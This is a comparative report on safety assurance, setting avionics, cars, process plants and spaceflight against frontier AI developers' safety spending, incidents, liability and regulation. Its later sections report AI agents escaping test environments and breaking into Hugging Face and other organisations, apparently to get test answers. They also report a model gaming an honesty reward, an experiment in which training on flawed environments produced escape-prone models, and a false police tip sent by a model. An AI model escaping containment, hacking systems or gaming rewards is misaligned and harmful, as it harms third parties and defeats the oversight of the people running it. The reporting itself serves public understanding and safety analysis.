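Without an authority's demand, other industries did not adopt everything in DO-178B. Nelson describes tool qualification as unique to civil aviation, and MC/DC was also rare elsewhere at the time. In the 1999 survey, most respondents with experience of these two activities predicted that their companies would cut them if they could, and the practice of other industries is consistent with that prediction. ISO 26262 later included both, so an industry may adopt such checks without an authority's demand once another industry has worked out how to do them and vendors sell the tools.

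### Process plants

An explosion can ruin the company that operates a refinery. British law also requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and since 1992 American rules have required operators of hazardous plants to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice.

A company normally needs no approval to sell a safety controller, so these duties affect it only through its customers. Once IEC 61508 existed, buying certified controllers became an obvious way for an operator to show good practice. Adoption has been wide but uneven, because customers can waive the certificate, as one of Esparza and Hochleitner's plants did for its sensors.

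### Commercial human spaceflight

American companies that fly people into space come closest to having only their reputation as a reason to protect passengers. The FAA licenses their launches, but mainly to protect people on the ground. A 2004 law bars it from regulating the safety of the people on board, except in response to a design or practice that has caused a serious injury or a dangerous event. Congress meant the ban to last eight years but has extended it several times, and the FAA's *Human Space Flight* gives the current end date as 1 January 2028.

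Liability is also weak. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle, and companies and passengers must waive claims against each other.

GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) provides the best evidence of what companies do in these conditions. Its staff interviewed all seven operators that had flown people or planned to do so before 2026, and all seven described safety measures that the FAA did not require:

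| Measure | Operators doing it or planning to |
|---|---|
| Extra training for crew and passengers | 6 of 7 |
| Extra safety features in the vehicle, such as a backup parachute system | 4 of 7 |
| Watching how people behave during flights, to find hazards | 3 of 7 |
| Rechecking the safety of the whole vehicle after any design change | 2 of 7 |

Some operators called this an ethical duty and good business, and one feared that a fatal flight could hurt the whole space tourism industry. They were describing their own conduct to an auditor that reports to Congress, so they had reason to make it sound good. Even so, only two said they recheck the whole vehicle, the measure closest to what DO-178C requires after a change.

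The operators mostly did this work in their own way. The FAA's advisory committee on commercial spaceflight, whose members include all the companies then flying people, called the industry's use of published safety standards "minimal". Congress had hoped that companies would develop common standards during the ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2023 RAND study did not find that the ban had helped, and the FAA suggested that the lack of regulation might be one reason there were so few standards.

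SpaceX is a partial exception because it had a customer, NASA, that could refuse to fly with it. To carry NASA's astronauts, a company has to meet NASA's safety standards, including a calculated chance of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270. GAO found that SpaceX generally used the same standards to obtain FAA licences for its later private flights. SpaceX had already paid for the design and much of the evidence by then, so this probably cost it little extra.

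Passengers have little chance of making such a demand themselves. One of the 36 American suborbital flights up to May 2025 ended in catastrophic failure, a rate of 2.8%. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07% to 14.5%. A company ten times as safe as its rivals could not yet prove it from its record.

### What the comparison supports

| Industry | Who can refuse the product | Exposure to lawsuits | Public reputation at stake | Common standard | How strictly applied |
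|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Civil authority | Yes | Yes | DO-178, from 1982 | Every objective for the level, with outside review |
| American cars | No authority before sale | High | High | ISO 26262, from 2011 | Voluntary, and the assessor may be in-house |
| Military aircraft | Government as buyer | Low | Low | DO-178B or C, still "recent" in the US in 2014 | Depends on the contract and the country |
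| Process plants | Customer, who may waive the certificate | Mainly the operator | Low for the maker | IEC 61508, from 1998 | Varies between plants |
| Human spaceflight | NASA, for its own astronauts | Low | High | Few published standards in use | Each company decides, except for NASA |

Manufacturers comply strictly with a detailed standard where someone else can refuse the product and insists on the standard. That can be a customer as well as an authority, which explains why DO-178 spread to military aircraft. The car industry is evidence that liability and reputation are not enough by themselves, since both were strong for decades before it had a common standard. In spaceflight, concern for reputation seems to lead to safety work, but not to much agreement on how to do it or what evidence to keep.

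These inferences are weak. Suppose two of the five industries count as strict, and the same two have a buyer or authority that insists on the standard. Five industries form ten possible pairs, so this match would occur by chance one time in ten. Someone who tried four pressures, each present in two industries, would have a 34% chance of finding at least one such match (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34). The classification is also a judgement, because process plants could be classed as strict or not.

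The industries differ in other ways that affect assurance. Airliners carry more people than cars, and spaceflight is young, with only 51 licensed or permitted flights by May 2025 and vehicles that have little in common. The five cases are also not independent, because car makers adapted IEC 61508, military buyers borrowed DO-178, and many avionics suppliers serve both civil and military customers. The comparison suggests that prior approval, or a customer acting in its place, is the most likely cause of strict compliance, but good direct evidence to the contrary would outweigh it.

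### Where the explanations part

Much of the argument about motives is over facts that nobody has collected. People who see DO-178C as good engineering expect companies to do nearly the same work without it, while people who think companies comply mainly for market access expect them to drop the most expensive parts. Internal budgets could settle this if one company had built similar software with and without the requirement. Boeing's military and civil programmes might allow this comparison, as might instruments that a company sells for both certified and amateur-built aircraft.

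A change in the rules would be an even better test, because the company and its engineers stay the same. One such change was the FAA's decision to accept Level C instead of Level A software for the most critical functions in the simplest single-engine aircraft. Timesheets from before and after the decision would show which tests companies kept running once they were no longer required.

Spaceflight may soon provide a test of whether liability works without regulation. The ban on regulating passengers' safety ends in January 2028, and the liability arrangements for passengers expire that September. The FAA takes years to write a rule, so if Congress extends neither date, companies could for a time face more lawsuits but still no passenger-safety rule. Extra verification during that period would be evidence that liability works on its own. The 1994 Act on light aircraft could not provide this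 evidence, because it left in place most of the incentive to design new aircraft well. But Congress has extended the ban so often that the test may never happen.

People also disagree about whether companies sought strict rules or only tolerated them. Established companies have reason to want strict rules if one company's accident hurts all the others, or if compliance keeps out newcomers. The spaceflight operators on the FAA's advisory committee had both reasons, yet they unanimously defended the ban. A SpaceX executive argued that early rules could freeze designs before companies had found the safest ones, and doubted that the FAA had enough staff. The operators may therefore object to the timing more than to regulation itself, which many in the industry call inevitable.

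The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* claims that early airlines and aircraft makers went through the same stages, and that the aviation industry itself sought regulation once some operators were ignoring standards and hurting everyone else. The Alliance is an advocacy group and uses this history to argue against regulating spaceflight yet, so the claim needs checking against letters and testimony from the 1920s. As with DO-178B, committee papers would be the best evidence on any future spaceflight rule. The FAA set up a committee in 2023 to advise on spaceflight rules, but its report was still not public in May 2025.

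The hardest disagreement to settle is whether companies paid because they feared the cost of an accident or because they feared exclusion from the market. Either fear would justify the expense for a large airliner maker, but the two lead to different behaviour once a company has met every objective. DO-178C sets the same objectives for a fleet of 100 aircraft as for one of 5,000, although the expected cost of accidents grows with the fleet. A company that feared accidents would therefore do more verification for the larger fleet, while one that feared only exclusion would stop at the objectives for both. Comparing verification hours for software at the same level across fleets of different sizes would show which motive companies acted on.

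## What frontier AI developers spend on safety

Verification takes about half the effort in a Level A project. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have given a few safety figures that look far lower. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). But shares of effort and computing aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show which industry is more careful.

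### What would count

Several kinds of work could reasonably count as AI safety, and only some of them resemble verification:

| Activity | What the developer pays for | Nearest equivalent in certified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Learning why models act against their developers' intentions and how to prevent it | Research on methods, outside any one project |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Finding out whether a model could, for instance, break into computer systems | Hazard assessment |
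| Outside evaluation | Giving independent testers access and support | Independent assessment and the authority's review |
| Safeguards | Programs that block prohibited requests and answers | A safety function, such as the shutoff valve on a tank |
| Security | Protecting the model from theft and containing it during tests | Little in DO-178C |
| Monitoring | Watching what models do in training, tests and use | Failure records in a plant |

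Counting everything in the table would make AI developers look better than avionics companies, which do not count a shutoff valve or a research programme as verification. Counting only what developers call safety would make them look worse, because avionics verification also includes testing whether the product does its job. For the spoiler software, it includes testing that the panels rise after landing and that they stay down in flight. An AI developer that tests whether a new model writes better code would probably call that ordinary research.

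Some safety spending would happen even if developers had no concern for safety, because security also protects trade secrets and broken training tasks are worth fixing anyway. As with verification, total safety spending is therefore larger than the extra cost of being safe.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing and publish how much goes to making models more capable and how much to other work. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error in these figures to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's computing, the error could be as large as the share Anthropic reports for safety.

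### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its requests for extra processors. They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*,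 a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, gives a figure of 1% to 2% but does not explain how it was calculated.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team 20% of the 2023 amount each year, which would have been 6.7% of its total compute after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three, in July 2026.

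### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic published its compute estimate on 17 September 2026. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their compute.

News reports disagree about the result. According to EconoTimes, safety took about 6% of research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, while AI-driven research took about 12%. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. The 6% figure is safer because it appears in both accounts, but it is still the company's own estimate for a single week.

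Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company's staff figures do not show how many people work on safety in total. The effort began in April. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

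Anthropic announced a larger move on 30 November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were joining them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi, which cites the company's share prospectus. On that headcount, the 150 engineers were 2.8% of staff and the 100 were 1.9%. The 150 were probably a larger share in April, when the fast-growing company would have had fewer employees.

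Spending on outside evaluation is harder to count. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Part of the cost is the time Anthropic's staff spend helping them, which a company could easily record under other work.

A delay can cost more than any of this without appearing in a safety budget. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. Assuming the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in sales.

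Safety research has a similar hidden drawback when compute is scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers reduces their service but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Which option involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers gain when development finishes.

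In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety early lowers the chance of a catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. The size of the reduction also depends on the model's assumption about how productive safety research is, so the result can't show how much safety a real developer would get for its money.

### Rough bounds on the total

None of these figures is a safety budget, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of one. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of about $17.0 billion. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, leaving about $8.0 billion for staff and everything else.

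The 6% share for safety compute falls as the total it is measured against grows. The table is based on the assumptions that the July share held for the whole half-year and that research and development used half of all compute.

| Denominator | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 6% |
| All compute and infrastructure | 3% |
| All operating costs | 1.6% |

An estimate of total safety spending also has to include staff:

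safety share of all costs = (0.06 × *r* × $8.95 billion + *p* × $8.0 billion) / $17.0 billion

Here *r* is the share of compute used for research and development, and *p* is the share of the other costs that goes to safety. Both are unknown, so the two cases below use assumed values. The low value of *p* is close to the 150 engineers' share of staff.

| Case | *r* | *p* | Safety spending in six months | Share of all costs |
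|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 3% | $0.4 billion | 2% |
| High | 75% | 20% | $2.0 billion | 12% |

The true figure could lie outside this range. For example, the formula leaves out the safeguards that check customers' requests and Claude's answers in real time, because they run on the compute that serves customers. If that compute were half of the total and the safeguards used 5% of it, they would add 1.3 percentage points.

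Total operating costs are also the wrong denominator for a comparison with avionics. Answering customers' requests is more like flying an aircraft than developing its software, and calculations of verification's share of avionics development costs leave out fuel. Without the compute that serves customers, the range becomes 4% to 14%. That is still far below half, but the range excludes the ordinary testing that avionics companies count as verification.

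### What AI laws might add

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that for a high-risk AI system costing about €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. These figures are a poor guide to frontier models because the Commission was pricing systems for specific uses, such as screening job applicants, and the EU added its rules and code of practice for general-purpose models later.

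The EU code and the frontier laws of California and New York mainly require risk assessments, published safety plans and incident reports. The cost of this work depends only partly on the developer's size. Suppose, using invented figures, that the work takes 100 employees at $500,000 each and that an annual audit, such as Illinois requires from 2028, costs $10 million. The total of $60 million would be 0.15% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which Josh You puts at close to $40 billion a year. In 2023, when Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute, it would have been 14% of compute spending.

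As in avionics, a fixed cost that is minor for a large company could be serious for a small one, unless the law exempts small companies. For a company of Anthropic's size, a delay would matter much more than the paperwork. The $780 million in sales from the earlier example is 13 times the assumed cost of compliance.

### No written requirements to check against

A tester can prove that the spoiler code is wrong because someone wrote down when the panels may extend. A language model learns from examples and from rewards for outputs that score well, and no document lists the correct output for every input. Developers can write general principles for a model's behaviour, but a tester can't always determine the correct output from a principle such as "be honest".

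A model can earn a reward without meeting the requirement behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was adding excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model also addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

Structural coverage doesn't help much either. The program that runs a language model does much the same arithmetic for every request, so a few requests could exercise most of its code. MC/DC on that code might be cheap, but it would reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves, because the behaviour comes from the numbers set in training.

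Developers can still check the parts of the process that do have a specification. In April 2026, Anthropic paused changes for about a month to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. During the pause, it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after they were repaired. It now requires its training environments to meet an agreed specification.

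This resembles DO-178C's review of requirements and also depends on the reviewers. Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. It suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Anthropic also tested what happens without such checks. Nobody has published a similar experiment for DO-178B. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that badly flawed training is dangerous, but it doesn't measure how much risk the company's normal reviews remove, because Anthropic chose environments with known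 flaws.

### No cost per line, and new tests for each version

Cost per line of code has no useful equivalent for an AI model. Dividing the cost of safety work by the number of weights (the values set in training) would make a larger model look cheaper to test even if the testers did the same work. Cost per released version is a better measure, but some versions involve much more new training than others.

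The effects of a change are also harder to contain in an AI model than in avionics software. An avionics team that alters one requirement can use its trace records to find the affected code and tests, and rerun only those tests. Further training can change a model's behaviour in tasks that nobody meant to affect, as the notes to "the reviewer" showed, so a developer has reason to repeat most of its safety tests for each new version.

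AI developers release new versions quickly. thezvi partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 on customers' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and expects Opus 5.5 to improve growth in the fourth. If thorough testing cost a hypothetical $100 million per version, testing four versions a year would cost $400 million, or about 1% of Anthropic's annual compute and infrastructure spending. An aircraft manufacturer can spread a $100 million verification cost over many years of production. AI developers can reuse automated tests, so later rounds should cost less, but they need new tests for harder tasks and new risks.

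Tests can become more dangerous as models improve. Anthropic's three incidents happened during cybersecurity tests because an outside company had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run in real time. Avionics companies don't have this expense because flight software doesn't try to escape its test environment.

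## Which of these pressures act on frontier AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was the best known of several such incidents that year. The reactions of customers, courts and governments give some idea of which pressures on avionics companies also act on AI developers.

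### The incidents and the pauses

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in software. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators think the agent guessed that Hugging Face might store the test's answers and tried to get them instead of solving the problems. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of this kind.

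Other developers soon disclosed break-ins of their own. The July to September dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the October entry from Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

| Made public in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
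| 30 July | Anthropic | Reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | Its Muse model broke into another company during a misconfigured test |
| 18 September | Google | Disclosed, after a newspaper's inquiry, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May |
| October | Anthropic | A model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide |

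OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours. OpenAI then paused more of its work on its most capable models, and later that month it shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Accidents and reputation

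The pauses are the best evidence that AI developers fear accidents. OpenAI gave up any revenue from GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No US rule required either company to stop, and a company that cared only about being allowed to sell would have continued.

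Anthropic may be freer than most companies to accept such costs. Its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of its shareholders. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors cannot easily force it to put growth first. But thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus, and takes it to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A month later, however, Anthropic postponed training its next model.

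OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra simply because it was a poor product, rather than to protect the public. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, and a customer who gives an agent access to company files doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions. Withdrawal was also cheaper for OpenAI than for Boeing, because OpenAI could go on selling its previous model, while Boeing had no other new airliner to sell in place of the 737 MAX.

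Anthropic's figures do not show that the incidents drove customers away. The Indian Express reports that over 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that for every $100 its customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spent $900, even though some of them had left. The rate can hide departures, because it would also be 900% if customers with a tenth of the earlier spending had left and the rest had increased theirs tenfold. Most of the year also came before the incidents.

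The third quarter is a better test. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, a rise of almost 150%. Growth slowed sharply, then, in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed its break-ins. thezvi blames unpopular models and believes that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI. Customers worried about break-ins would probably not have moved to OpenAI, the company behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's figures are less certain, because press reports that its revenue kept rising rely on unnamed sources.

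Investors were not put off either. Anthropic's prospectus warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Its listing on 19 November still raised $81 billion, the largest share offering on record, and Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mentions reports of orders for six times the available shares. Nobody can repeat Chalk's study of aircraft manufacturers here, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July.

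Customers had little reason to leave, because the agents attacked other organisations rather than the people who pay for ChatGPT or Claude. A customer who wanted a developer with a clean record would also have had to rule out Meta and Google. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman defended the company by saying California was singling it out over a problem at "every major AI lab".

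The damage may instead fall on the industry as a whole. In a poll cited by CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. If that mistrust reduced sales, every developer would gain from a common rule, as aircraft manufacturers would if crashes put people off flying. So far the mistrust has appeared in polls but not in revenue. Fear of accidents does seem to affect some developers, but as in spaceflight, each company decides for itself how much to do to prevent them.

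### Liability

Lawsuits came faster than any loss of customers. On 29 September, a non-profit law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order to stop the agents from hacking again, and that OpenAI calls the case meritless. Eight American states and the Canadian province of British Columbia have also sued OpenAI. British Columbia alleges that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting.

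The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents in October. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices and has used this power against companies that failed to secure customers' data. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable if their cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks.

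California's case is the most serious so far. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition, and wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted all 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the penalty would be $88 million, about as much as Anthropic earned every 12 hours in the third quarter. A court order could matter more than the penalty. California wants OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and an order requiring them would give other developers their first court-approved example of adequate precautions.

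Frontier AI developers currently have no agreed standard of care. In the spoiler example, the family's expert could point to a test that DO-178C required and the maker skipped. An expert witness against OpenAI would have to rely on the company's own promises, the EU's code of practice or other developers' habits. If other developers automatically stop a training run when an agent escapes, the alleged two hours on 20 September look careless. If none of them do, OpenAI can call its practice normal, though American courts do not have to treat normal practice as reasonable.

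Victims may also struggle to show whose model harmed them. In September, AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website. The research group Transluce found that the agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, says that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By contrast, investigators can easily identify the maker of a crashed aircraft and usually recover a flight recorder. If victims can trace only one AI incident in four, developers' expected damages fall by three-quarters.

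### What the new European directive covers

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, removes some of these obstacles. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software, including cloud software, as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. If the company refuses to disclose evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that a court judging whether an AI product is defective can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

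The directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if it had been in force. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and it applies to products on the market, while the most capable model in the attack was unreleased. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover lost money, which is probably the most common harm an AI agent can do to its user.

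The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including who should pay for harm during testing. The centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive the directive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some countries have acted on their own. Since 30 September, Italian courts have been able to presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and victims can claim directly from the defendant's insurer (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*). Other countries are late even with the new EU Product Liability Directive. Spain's preparations are still at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product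 Liability Directive* (2026).

### Insurance and the largest losses

Aviation insurers do not seem to charge less for carefully developed software, but AI insurers might, because they often run simulated tests of a model before they agree to cover it. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls this testing a de facto audit. However, the policies are too small for the largest developers, which want billions of dollars of cover that nobody sells. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million.

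By mid-2026, other insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states. Some specialist policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most language models. Allen (2026) worries in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that this will discourage companies from using AI. The exclusions could also lead companies to demand more evidence of safety before they buy.

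National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without insurance, the developer pays until it runs out of money. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cites pre-listing valuations of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The table uses the lower figure and assumes that a court makes the developer pay for all the harm.

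| Harm | The most the developer can pay | Share of the harm | Share of the developer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | 100% | 0.007% |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 100% | 6.7% |
| $10 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 15% | 100% |

Fear of damages therefore puts little pressure on developers to prevent incidents like those of 2026, which cost too little, and only partial pressure to prevent the catastrophes that Anthropic warns about. It should be strongest for accidents that cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. No developer has had such an accident, and a victim would still have to trace the harm to a model and win in court. But large developers are better targets for a lawsuit than the small avionics supplier that could lose only $50 million. thezvi calculates that Anthropic, for example, had $131 billion on hand before its share sale.

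### Market access

The European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and to fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing the market would soon cost more than the fine:

months of exclusion that cost as much as the maximum fine = 12 × 0.03 / EU share of revenue

If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a full year, it would total $67.2 billion, and the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The EU shares in the table are assumptions.

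| EU share of revenue | Revenue lost in a year of exclusion | Exclusion that costs as much as the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.7 billion | 3.6 months |
| 20% | $13.4 billion | 1.8 months |
| 30% | $20.2 billion | 1.2 months |

A developer shut out of Europe also saves the cost of the computing it would have used to serve customers there. If that cost is half the lost revenue, the periods in the last column double. On the other hand, the fine is smaller than it looks for a fast-growing company, because the AI Act bases it on the previous year's turnover. If revenue has grown tenfold since then, 3% of the old turnover is only 0.3% of the new. A developer should worry much more about exclusion than about the fine, provided it believes the Commission would use its power to exclude.

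The Commission has so far only asked questions. It sent requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). It then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and sent them more questions on 6 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack began. Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although developers must report them, and that formal investigations could follow.

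The companies may also have a legal defence. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

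Airbus can't deliver a new type of aircraft until the aviation authority is satisfied, so any delay costs Airbus money. The European Commission can't hold back OpenAI's models in this way. OpenAI can sell a new model straight away and keep selling it while the Commission finds the problem and builds a case. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use outside experts for testing, which resembles DO-178C's independence rule, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

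The United States has less to enforce. In September, six technology companies signed a non-binding accord at the White House that promises internal controls and outside auditors. The FTC's investigation became public the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Mills reports that two senators have proposed an AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or $91 million a year for a continuing violation. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down.

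Large customers could refuse to buy unsafe models even if no law required it, as NASA does with spacecraft and refineries do with uncertified controllers. Anthropic expects to depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future, which should give those customers influence. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company has agreed to cover other parties' losses without limit (uncapped indemnities). If those parties were customers, they bargained for compensation. There is no public sign that customers have required a common safety certificate before buying.

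Exclusion from the market explains strict compliance in avionics better than any other pressure. For AI developers, exclusion is still only a threat, and in the United States it is barely a threat.

### Entry barriers and what the companies ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have supported two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Amodei goes further and wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants governments to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved too.

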